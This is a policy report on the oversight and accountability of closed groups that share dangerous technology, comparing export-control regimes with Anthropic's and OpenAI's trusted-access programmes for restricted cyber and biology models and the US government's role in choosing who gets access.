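# Oversight of closed groups that share dangerous technology, from export-control regimes to AI trusted-access programmes

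## What is a closed technology club, and to whom should it answer?

A closed technology club is a group of states or organisations that shares, or jointly controls, a dangerous technology and decides who may join. For example, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's nuclear test of 1974. The Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons, followed in 1985. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) traces its founding to a United Nations investigation of chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war, which revealed that precursor chemicals and equipment had come from several Western states. The Wassenaar Arrangement has covered conventional arms and "dual-use" goods (civilian products with military uses) since 1996, and a fourth group covers missiles.

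Computer security also has clubs. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, links the teams that deal with break-ins and malicious software. Selected firms learn of software flaws through advance-warning lists before the public does. AI developers run the newest clubs, trusted-access programmes that give vetted users capabilities the public does not get.

Closed technology clubs usually have a good reason for secrecy. But a club that picks its own members has power over those it turns away and over everyone who would be harmed if a member were careless, and it is not obvious who can hold it accountable.

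### Clubs that refuse and clubs that share

The nuclear, chemical and biological, and arms groups are supplier groups, whose members already make or trade the dangerous goods. Members meet to agree which items need an export licence and to tell one another whom they have refused. The groups themselves do not ship goods or forbid exports. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, each state has sole responsibility for deciding whether to transfer an item. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) likewise leave the decision to each government. The typical failure is therefore undercutting, in which one member approves an export that is essentially the same as one another member has refused. Members try to prevent this with denial notices, which are confidential reports of the exports they have turned down.

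The advance-warning lists, the AI programmes and FIRST are sharing groups, which pass something dangerous to their own members. A firm on an advance-warning list learns of a flaw early so that it can prepare a fix, but in the meantime anyone who works there could sell the details. A bank with access to a restricted AI model can search its own systems for weaknesses, but it could also search someone else's. The risk is that a member will leak or misuse what the club shares, and each new member adds to that risk. FIRST fits this description least well, because much of what it gives its members is contact with one another. Many sharing groups have a host, the single party that owns the shared technology and runs the club, such as the developer of an AI model.

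The division is not perfectly sharp, because supplier groups also have to trust their members with secrets. Members of the Australia Group, for example, give one another risk assessments of particular countries and case studies of illicit procurement, which could help a smuggler.

### What it means to answer for something

People use the word "accountability" for almost anything good about an institution, which makes it hard to tell whether a given club has any. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. The forum must be a specific person or body, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist.

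The consequences need only be possible, and the forum need not impose them itself. Bovens gives the example of ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but can still be very effective at getting wrongs put right.

Bovens's test is stricter than it looks. The chair of the Australia Group publishes a statement after each plenary, the annual meeting of all members, summarising the main outcomes and the technical issues discussed. By Bovens's test that is only transparency, because the statement is addressed to the general public and nobody in particular has a right to question the chair about it. Non-members could ask questions at the Group's regional dialogues, but they could not impose any consequences. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI laboratories. It argues that a record of who took a decision provides answerability,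 and that accountability begins only where the explanation can lead to correction, remedy or sanction.

### Seven mechanisms, most of them weak

Bovens wrote about the European Union, which has courts and a parliament, but closed clubs mostly have neither. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) identifies seven mechanisms that already hold power to account in the absence of a world government. All seven have some counterpart in a closed club.

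- Hierarchical accountability is the hold of superiors over subordinates inside one organisation. The officials of the Australia Group's secretariat work in Australia's foreign ministry and answer to their managers there.
- Supervisory accountability runs between organisations, where one acts on behalf of another. The Wassenaar plenary sets up working groups and decides what to do with their recommendations.
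- Fiscal accountability belongs to whoever pays. Australia alone carries the cost of chairing the Australia Group and running its secretariat, so the other members have little money to withhold.
- Legal accountability needs formal rules and a court or something like one. A national court can punish an exporter who ships a listed item without a licence, but the lists and guidelines do not legally bind the member states themselves, as researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out.
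- Market accountability works through customers and investors. A company that one AI developer turns away can take its business to a rival.
- Peer accountability arises when organisations judge their counterparts. An Australia Group member that wants to license an export essentially identical to one another member has refused must consult that member first.
- Public reputational accountability is the cost of a bad name. Outsiders came to see the Australia Group as a secret, cartel-like body, and it responded by explaining more of its decisions in public.

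Grant and Keohane's seven accountability mechanisms do not include the power to block a decision beforehand. They count that power as a check or balance, because accountability in their sense always operates after the fact. The consensus rule, which lets any one member stop a decision, therefore constrains a supplier group but does not hold it to account.

Grant and Keohane were pessimistic about informal networks of officials from different governments, such as central bankers or securities regulators. The supplier groups closely resemble these networks, which have some peer accountability but little of any other kind. Cooperation inside them "could easily become collusion against the interests of outsiders". Grant and Keohane saw diversity as the safeguard, since members with different interests may restrain each other.

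The recent history of the Wassenaar Arrangement only partly supports that hope. Its members are diverse, including Russia, the United States and most of Europe. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta, writing for SIPRI in 2026, report that Russia has been vetoing new entries to the control lists. Yet the members kept discussing controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing, and these controls have since become national and EU law, so buyers outside the club gained little from the disagreement.

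### Members, people at risk and people turned away

The seven mechanisms reflect an underlying disagreement about whom the powerful should answer to. Grant and Keohane distinguish a delegation model, in which the powerful answer to those who entrusted them with power, from a participation model, in which they answer to those whom their decisions affect. Their example is the World Bank, which can answer to the finance ministers who fund it or to the poor people it is meant to help, and the two groups may want different things.

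Delegation works tolerably for a supplier group, because its diplomats answer to their governments and some of those governments answer to voters. It works much less well for an AI developer, because nobody delegated power to the developer. Grant and Keohane add that a firm's shareholders are unlikely to object to conduct that benefits the firm at the expense of outsiders. Customers in a trusted-access programme are probably also unlikely to object, since a company with early access to a powerful model has no strong reason to complain that its competitors lack it.

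The outsiders have different interests. Some bear the risk, like the residents of a town whose waterworks run on software with an unpatched flaw, and they may well want a small club with strict entry. Others have asked to join and been refused, or want to buy the technology and cannot, and they want a larger club. Bovens calls the difficulty of answering to several forums with different standards the "problem of many eyes". In a closed club, it also lets members deflect complaints from anyone they have refused by citing the safety of the people at risk.

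China is the best-documented case of a state kept out of supplier groups. It belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but its applications to the other three, made in the 2000s, stalled because members were concerned about its proliferation record. In The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), the trade specialist William Reinsch says there is "no question that they are not there yet" on the norms that members expect. China brought resolutions to the UN General Assembly against "undue" restrictions on technology for peaceful uses. Votes in favour rose from 78 in 2021 to 94 in 2022 and 105 in 2024, according to SIPRI (2024).

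The General Assembly votes were a public judgement of a sort, and support went well beyond China's allies. But they are hard to read as a judgement on the clubs alone, because many supporters were at least as angry about sanctions and national export controls. Some Western states replied that there is no evidence that export controls measurably hold back development. The SIPRI researchers found few if any signs that the votes had affected the groups' substantive work, and the members faced no consequences they had to take seriously.

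AI programmes have produced outsiders much faster. The US government's "trusted partner" programme gives chosen companies early access to the most advanced models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America, and reported confusion about the programme outside the administration. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangers, would not get the two companies' new models. The institute is hard to place in any simple scheme because it would be refused access and also exists to protect people at risk.

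A club can answer to a definite body that represents outsiders, but answering to everyone affected is impractical. Grant and Keohane remark that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could claim a part in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. Members are well placed to judge whether the club works, since they use it, but they often gain from excluding others and bear only part of the risk, which makes them poor judges of whom the club refuses and how much risk it puts on others.

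### What an outsider may need to know

Any such body needs information, but clubs can reasonably object that some of what they know would help an attacker. In principle, a club can guard its hazard information closely and still publish its process information. Hazard information is detail that would help someone cause harm, such as an unpatched flaw or the way to exploit it. Process information describes how the club works, such as its entry criteria, how many members it has, how many applicants it refuses, and how many breaches it has had.

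The Australia Group, a supplier group, already publishes its membership criteria, its control lists and the factors it weighs before adding an item, but keeps its deliberations and denial notices confidential. Rosenbacke and colleagues base their proposal for AI laboratories on a similar division. A laboratory would disclose its governance arrangements but not its capabilities. It could keep the contents of a decision record secret, but not the record's existence.

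Some information about a club's process is also dangerous to disclose. A denial notice records a decision of the club, but a weapons buyer who sees it learns which purchase has attracted attention and which supplier to avoid next time. A membership list is procedural too, but attackers could use a sharing group's list to choose where to break in. If they learn that an advance-warning list is discussing a certain product, they know where to look, even if nobody mentions the flaw. Entry criteria can cause the same problem. Under US Executive Order 14409, the level of cyber capability that brings an AI model into the government's early-access scheme is classified.

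Disclosing numbers is usually safer than disclosing names, but "one refusal this year, in the energy sector" may identify the applicant to anyone who works in that sector. The details of a flaw do little harm once every user has installed the fix, so an outsider can then examine how the club handled it.

### Four differences between the clubs

A rule that works in one club may fail in another, depending largely on who the members are, what they receive, how long the danger lasts and whether anyone is in charge.

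| Club | Members | Copy or service | How long the hazard lasts | One host in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 states | Copy, of confidential reports | Years or decades | No; the chair rotates yearly |
| Australia Group | 42 states and the EU | Copy, of confidential reports | Decades | Partly; Australia always chairs, but members decide by consensus |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | States | Copy, of confidential reports | Decades | No |
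| FIRST | Response teams from firms, governments and universities | Copy, of warnings and technical details | Mostly weeks or months | No; members elect a board |
| Flaw advance-warning lists | Mostly firms and software projects | Copy, of the flaw report | Days to months, until users install the fix | Usually; a software maker or list administrator |
| AI trusted-access programmes | Mostly firms | Service | Uncertain; until defences improve or similar models spread | Usually the developer, but governments may intervene |

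Which of the seven mechanisms can constrain a club's members depends on whether they are states or firms. A firm answers to customers, a regulator and courts, while a state that ignores an export guideline faces little more than disapproval from its peers.

The difference between a copy and a service matters most after something has gone wrong. A list that shares flaw reports can stop sending new ones to a member, but it cannot take back those the member has read, whereas an AI host can end access to a model overnight. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic took its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline within days of unveiling them, to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure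 providers. An AI host therefore has a far stronger sanction than any older club, and can do more harm to a member it treats unfairly. But a member who loses access still knows about any flaws they have already found with the model.

A closed club can give a full account only once the hazard has passed, which may take weeks for a software flaw but may never happen for a nerve-agent precursor. A supplier group therefore cannot put off its explanations until then.

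It is already doubtful that everyone knows whom to hold accountable for the AI programmes, as they should when there is a single host. OpenAI said in June 2026 that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, described power over access as shifting from the companies to the government. When several parties shape a decision, outsiders struggle to find the one who should answer for it, which Bovens calls the "problem of many hands". If a company were refused access to such a model, the developer and the government could each say the other was responsible, the developer because the government decided and the government because the model belongs to the developer.

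## How do AI companies decide who gets their restricted models?

Anthropic and OpenAI each run one trusted-access programme for cybersecurity and another for biology. Each company writes the entry rules, reads the applications and monitors what members do. The US government helps choose users for the most dangerous work and for some new models, but the companies decide most applications by themselves.

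Members often get the same model as everyone else, with fewer filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable, which anyone can use, and Mythos, which requires approval, as the same underlying model. Fable has automated safeguards that block much of what security researchers and biologists want to do, and Anthropic relaxes some of them for approved accounts. OpenAI also relaxes safeguards on its general models for approved customers, and reserves specialised security models for them. Because filters can be adjusted, both companies can offer different levels of access, and both have sorted their security users into tiers.

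### Anthropic's path from 50 partners to open applications

In early April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) names Microsoft, Nvidia and Google among the first members. It also relays a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had since received access.

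The 150 or so organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wanted to add industries that the first group had mostly missed, such as power, water and healthcare, and looked for organisations where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet security requirements before getting access.

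That is a reasonable way to ration something scarce, but it favours very large organisations. A town's water company could hardly pass a test of 100 million people, though it might benefit indirectly if its software supplier passed. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced capabilities, far more than a company can select individually.

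A week after the June expansion, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5 for vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company was working on a more standardised access programme but had no clear timeline. Anthropic already had a modest programme, the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the filters on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced on 6 October that the company was dividing that programme into three tiers and including Mythos in all of them.

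In April only about 50 hand-picked organisations could use Mythos. By December an individual researcher with a paid account, a passport and a description of their work could apply for access and expect an answer in about two days.

### What Anthropic asks of applicants

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the rules in force in early December. The lowest tier, Defense Access, is open to organisations and individuals and covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Applicants prove their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they protect their accounts with more than a password.

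Red Team Access is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Only organisations can apply, and each may have up to 75 users. A company's in-house team must show that the company has a serious security programme, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and give some evidence of skill, such as staff certifications or published research. Anthropic aims to answer within two weeks but says demand has slowed reviews.

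A specialist testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a single recognised credential, such as full membership of FIRST. Anthropic is therefore relying on the admission decisions of an older group. A small firm that has no other credential and gets into a dispute with FIRST could now also lose an easy route to a powerful AI model.

Specialized Access is for testing systems whose failure would be a disaster, such as flight operating systems, power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Each organisation may have up to 25 users, and must explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each of these applications with the US government and sets no target time for a decision. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already had.

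Some conduct is banned at every level, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Members may use their access only on their own organisation's systems, or for independent research within the rules. A firm that wants to use its access for clients needs a second approval for each service or product.

Much of the security checking relies on trust. The higher tiers require background checks, organisation-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic, but applicants only have to attest that these exist. Anthropic enforces other rules by technical means. For example, if an organisation in one of the two higher tiers exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

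Anthropic used to explain more about its refusals on the same page. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an applicant might fail because its main business was not defence, or because Anthropic could not confirm who it was. The company also considered the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the applicant to give them access. It was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. An export-licensing officer would ask much the same questions about a foreign buyer. By early December these grounds were no longer on the page, so a firm reading it would not learn that serving mainly police forces might count against it.

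The biology programme is newer. In August, Anthropic was setting it up with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. IntuitionLabs (2026) described it as invite-only in September. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists could apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Users approved for security work are still subject to the same biology filters.

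### OpenAI's path from identity checks to tiers

OpenAI began with many users and light checks, then added stricter levels. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, started in February 2026 with automated identity verification, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April, according to TestingCatalog, the company was opening it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offering more capability to those who gave better proof that they were defenders. Glasswing still had about 50 partners at that point.

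In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, a range of security products and services. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* called it a more open but still gated alternative to Mythos. By June OpenAI was describing Trusted Access as "the governance model for OpenAI Daybreak", so the access rules were now part of a product line. In August the company introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to The Stack.

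Individuals, businesses and governments can apply for OpenAI's Blue tier, which relaxes the safeguards on some general models for defensive work. The Red tier is only for businesses and covers advanced, authorised security testing. OpenAI releases capabilities to the two tiers at different speeds. In late November, Blue members had relaxed safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, but only organisations with Red approval could get them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November and requires another approval in addition to Red.

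Even Red members have some requests refused. SiliconANGLE reported in August that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model in that tier, to block particularly risky requests, such as those to look for weak points in live systems.

OpenAI says it considers four things in an application: proof of identity and trustworthiness, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last is vague enough to justify almost any choice, and a big security vendor will find it easier to satisfy than a school district. OpenAI's criteria for biology research are more definite. Applicants must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for their organisation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission.

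### The two security programmes side by side

The table compares the access rules that Anthropic and OpenAI had published by the start of December 2026.

| | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue and Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals with a paid account for the lowest tier; organisations for all three | Individuals aged 18 or over, businesses and governments for Blue; businesses only for Red |
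| What the company checks | Identity, type of work and stated security controls; evidence of skill and authorisation in the higher tiers | Identity, risk, intended use and likely benefit to wider security |
| Permitted uses | Defence; authorised attack testing; testing of critical infrastructure in the top tier | Defence in Blue; authorised attack testing and vulnerability research in Red |
| Work for customers | Needs separate approval for each service or product | Forbidden under Blue and Red; vendors can try the partner programme |
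| Logging and monitoring | Anthropic keeps data by default, and people review automated alerts; some customers are exempt | Approval brings no exemption from data retention, but a customer may have one separately |
| Withdrawal | In Anthropic's "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies | The access rules describe no procedure |
| Target time for a decision | Two days for Defense Access, two weeks for Red Team Access, none for Specialized Access | None given |
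| Missing from the rules | Numbers of applications, refusals and withdrawals; who reviews applications | The same, and how much weight each factor carries |

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the Anthropic programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for a model without its usual filters. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' prompts and the model's responses for 30 days by default, but organisations that already had an exemption from data retention can keep it when they join. Anthropic plans a system that would run automated checks on records stored by the customer. Until it is ready, nobody will be able to review some members' past use.

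The last row of the table matters most for accountability. Both companies describe in great detail what an applicant must do, down to the type of login, but their access rules contain almost nothing that would let an outsider judge the companies' own conduct. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake, but without a count of refusals, it is hard to know whether that means a handful or a third of them.

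### The unauthorised access to Mythos

The first known breach of either company's restrictions was of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A small group of people who talked on a private Discord channel gained access to it on the day in April that Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reported that one of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic, which helped the group get in. The group appears to have gone through an outside vendor's systems, and no careless member was involved.

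The group's unauthorised use of Claude Mythos came to light because a member gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The group had reportedly used the model continuously since its release, but not for cyberattacks. This is reassuring, although Bloomberg's evidence came at least partly from the group itself.

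The group could still use the model when Bloomberg published its story, so even if Anthropic had detected the intruders, it had not yet shut them out. Being able to revoke access overnight is of little help if the company does not know that an intruder has it.

Anthropic has not publicly tied any change in its access rules to the breach. Its current requirements for background checks and organisation-controlled devices would make a similar leak from a customer less likely. But these rules apply only to customers, and the group behind the breach gained access through a company that worked for Anthropic. External oversight of this kind of programme would have to cover the AI company's suppliers as well as its customers.

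### The case for letting the host decide alone

Speed is the best argument for letting the developer decide who gets access. In June Anthropic expected that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If that was right, defenders had a head start of a year at most. A body that met once a year and worked by consensus, as the supplier groups do, might still have been discussing whom to admit when that time ran out. Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months.

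The developer also knows the model best. It runs the tests, including one in which Mythos reportedly took 31 minutes to write working attack code for a known Windows flaw, according to Axios. It also sees which requests its filters stop and which they let through. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) used this kind of knowledge to argue that letting people instruct the model directly is riskiest, and that a tool that only returns a suggested repair is much safer. An outside panel would have struggled to work this out without the company's help.

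The host can narrow one customer's access or switch off a whole model, as Anthropic did in June on the government's orders. A committee would have to go through the host to do either. Customers, regulators and courts are also likely to pursue the host if things go badly. Johnson (2026), in *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO*, reports that Anthropic warned of severe cybersecurity and regulatory risks from its models ahead of its stock-market listing. It seems unfair to make a company liable for its members' conduct while someone else chooses the members.

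These arguments are strong for emergencies and routine applications, where an outside body would mostly add delay, but weaker for the entry criteria. Anthropic revises the criteria every few months, so it has time to consult other people about them. A company can also know how a model behaves without knowing how much a hospital's needs should count against a bank's.

### The host as seller and competitor

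The main objection to letting the host alone decide who gets access is that it has a commercial interest in the decision. Every member is a paying customer or might become one, and some sell products that compete with the host's.

The clearest example is software that scans code for security flaws. On 21 August Anthropic put Mythos 5 into its own scanner, Claude Security, for large business customers. Partners' products with the same model were "coming soon". In October Anthropic was still not reviewing applications from vendors that wanted to build such products through the access programme, though they could register interest. By December it accepted applications, but only for defensive products in which the customer cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Claude Security was by then using Mythos 5.2.

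There is a fair defence of this, because Claude Security returns findings and suggested repairs without letting the user instruct the model. It therefore follows the safety rule that Anthropic applies to others, and a company can vouch for its own controls sooner than for another company's. But a rival scanner built the same way still had to wait, which gave Claude Security a head start of weeks or months, whether or not anyone intended it.

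OpenAI has a similar conflict because it sells its own security tools. Its *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion in credits to spend on them. Security vendors that want OpenAI's cyber models inside their own products must join a separate partner programme, which OpenAI expanded in August (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* names Cloudflare and Cisco as the sort of company that takes part. Vendors submit an interest form, and OpenAI contacts those whose work is "a good fit", so a rejected vendor might reasonably wonder whether OpenAI turned it down for safety or commercial reasons.

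Membership is also valuable as a credential. The security firm Escape announced that it had joined both companies' programmes in the same month, and presented this as good for its business. A competitor that isn't a member may have to explain why to clients, even if its work is just as good.

The evidence does not show that the companies are abusing their position. Anthropic's first 50 partners included Google, one of its closest rivals in AI. Anthropic charges the same for Mythos 5.2, the restricted version, as for Fable 5.2. OpenAI warns customers that a purchase alone does not guarantee access. A firm that one company turns down can try the other, but only while their standards differ and their models are comparable.

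A company that earns money from every approved user also has a reason to approve too many, or to go easy on a large customer that misbehaves. Commercial interest can therefore make a company either too strict or too lenient, so a regulator could not fix the problem simply by telling companies to be stricter or more generous.

The incentives are also getting stronger. Johnson thinks Anthropic's filing to list on the stock market suggests that profit will shape its decisions about dangerous AI. In October, Anthropic began to supply infrastructure defenders with on-site engineers as well as models (Anthropic, 2026), so it may be vetting organisations where its own staff work.

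Separating the people who review applications from the people who sell would be an ordinary safeguard, but neither company promises this in its access rules. For customers who use Claude through one of Amazon's cloud services, access to the programme depends on an exemption from data retention, and Anthropic advises them to ask about it through their account team, the staff who manage the commercial relationship.

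## What part does the US government play in choosing who gets access?

The US government can influence who gets access to a powerful AI model in two main ways. Under Executive Order 14409, developers may show their most capable models to officials early and then choose the first outside users with them. Officials can also use export-control law, as they did in June 2026 when they forced two Anthropic models offline. Congress has not passed a licensing law for AI models, but some critics argue that the administration has created a licensing system anyway.

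### The scheme in Executive Order 14409

The AI executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days of government access to advanced models. An earlier, stricter draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Newsday reports that several companies had planned to send executives to a signing event for the earlier draft on 21 May, but the administration dropped that version after industry complaints. The signed order also adds a clause stating that it creates no mandate, according to Just Security.

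The scheme covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but not break into a computer. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) provides for four steps.

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of what a model can do in cyber operations, and decide what result makes it a "covered frontier model".
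2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides after consulting other officials.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

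The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before everyone else, so a bank on the list could get it a week or a year before its competitors.

The order also leaves open what happens if the developer wants to admit a hospital and the government does not, and it lists no criteria for choosing partners. The closest thing is a separate instruction to the Department of Homeland Security to help certain organisations, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Anthropic's early selection favoured very large partners and was likely to miss these organisations. The government could therefore correct a bias in the companies' choices, but a rural hospital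 still has no published criteria by which to judge its chances.

The order also created a second closed group, an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" run by the Treasury with the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The clearinghouse coordinates searches for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding so much sensitive information about models and threats could attract attackers. It also notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse.

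The licensing clause only stops officials from treating the order's section on frontier models as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". They can still use their powers under other laws, which a later clause expressly preserves. Newsday reported that, on the day of the signing, the White House said it was not overseeing all new models and that doing so would be government overreach. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of its powers under another law.

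### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department directed the company to keep foreign nationals from using either model. The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode "chaotic".

Anthropic responded by cutting off everyone, including Americans, probably because switching the models off was the only quick way to be sure of complying. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even if that person lives in the United States, and an AI company usually knows who pays for an account but not the citizenship of every employee who uses it.

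At this stage outsiders knew who the directive covered and that it was based on export-control law. The Congressional Research Service later described the case as involving a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities", which identifies the general concern but not the standard the government applied. Policy consultant Michelle De Mooy writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that customers discovered without warning that the government could switch off a critical supplier. They had no published criteria to consult and no defined way to get the models back.

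About two weeks after the directive, the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while the public was still waiting for Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but restoring it first makes sense if the government was worried mainly about who the users were, since Anthropic had already vetted the Mythos users and knew much more about them. The public learned what kinds of organisation qualified, but not how officials had chosen among them.

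De Mooy says the whole shutdown lasted nineteen days, so full access returned around the start of July. Because the government again published no criteria, other developers could not learn from the case which capability would lead to a similar directive, or what they would have to change to get one lifted.

The government can reasonably defend acting this way. If officials believed that a model gave attackers something new, they had to move within days, and a detailed explanation might have told those attackers what to try. But nationality is a poor guide to risk. A ban on foreign nationals excludes a defender at a British hospital and, if a company can block foreign nationals without also blocking Americans, leaves an American criminal with access.

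OpenAI had a milder experience the same month, when it limited GPT-5.6 for two weeks to customers the administration had approved. In De Mooy's view, the episode showed that much about the 30-day review was still unsettled, including when the 30 days begin and what justifies an extension.

### The secret framework and the list of about 100

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, the detailed arrangement between the government and developers. They reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had been able to read it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models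 with other governments. The last question matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, given the reports that it would be left out.

The framework is known to leave out open models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework depends on cooperation from developers, which the government cannot expect from laboratories in rival countries. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. Once an open model has abilities similar to those of a restricted model, keeping a company off the list of approved users does little to prevent misuse and mainly deprives that company of a better tool.

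By early August roughly 100 organisations had been approved for access, about half as many as Anthropic had chosen on its own for Project Glasswing. De Mooy thinks the list may be the most consequential part of the process, and calls it industrial policy without accountability. She expects researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place. Although the government is supposed to answer to voters, it has published no eligibility criteria, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI at least publish the conditions an applicant must meet.

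The Center for American Progress argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The June shutdown is the best evidence for this, because every large AI company has foreign customers and employees and would suffer badly from a similar directive. De Mooy thinks the companies probably decided resisting would harm them more than complying. They may also want to advertise that a model has completed the government's review.

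The comparison with licensing is inexact because, as De Mooy points out, an executive order cannot create new penalties and the government has no statutory authority to make companies hand over their models. The Congressional Research Service sees a real gap in that major developers may stay out. Still, for a company that has watched a competitor lose its newest products for nineteen days, participation is not a free choice in any ordinary sense. A formal licensing law might even leave that company better off, because Congress would have to write down what a licence required.

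### The executive order and accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump signed another executive order and, with six technology executives, an accord on AI safety. The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The change of name does not affect who has access to AI models.

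The accord is more substantial, though still voluntary. Trump signed it alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the draft himself (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces his idea to a White House state dinner the week before.

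Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do during training and use, including in cybersecurity and biology. It should also make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and is responsible for getting problems fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

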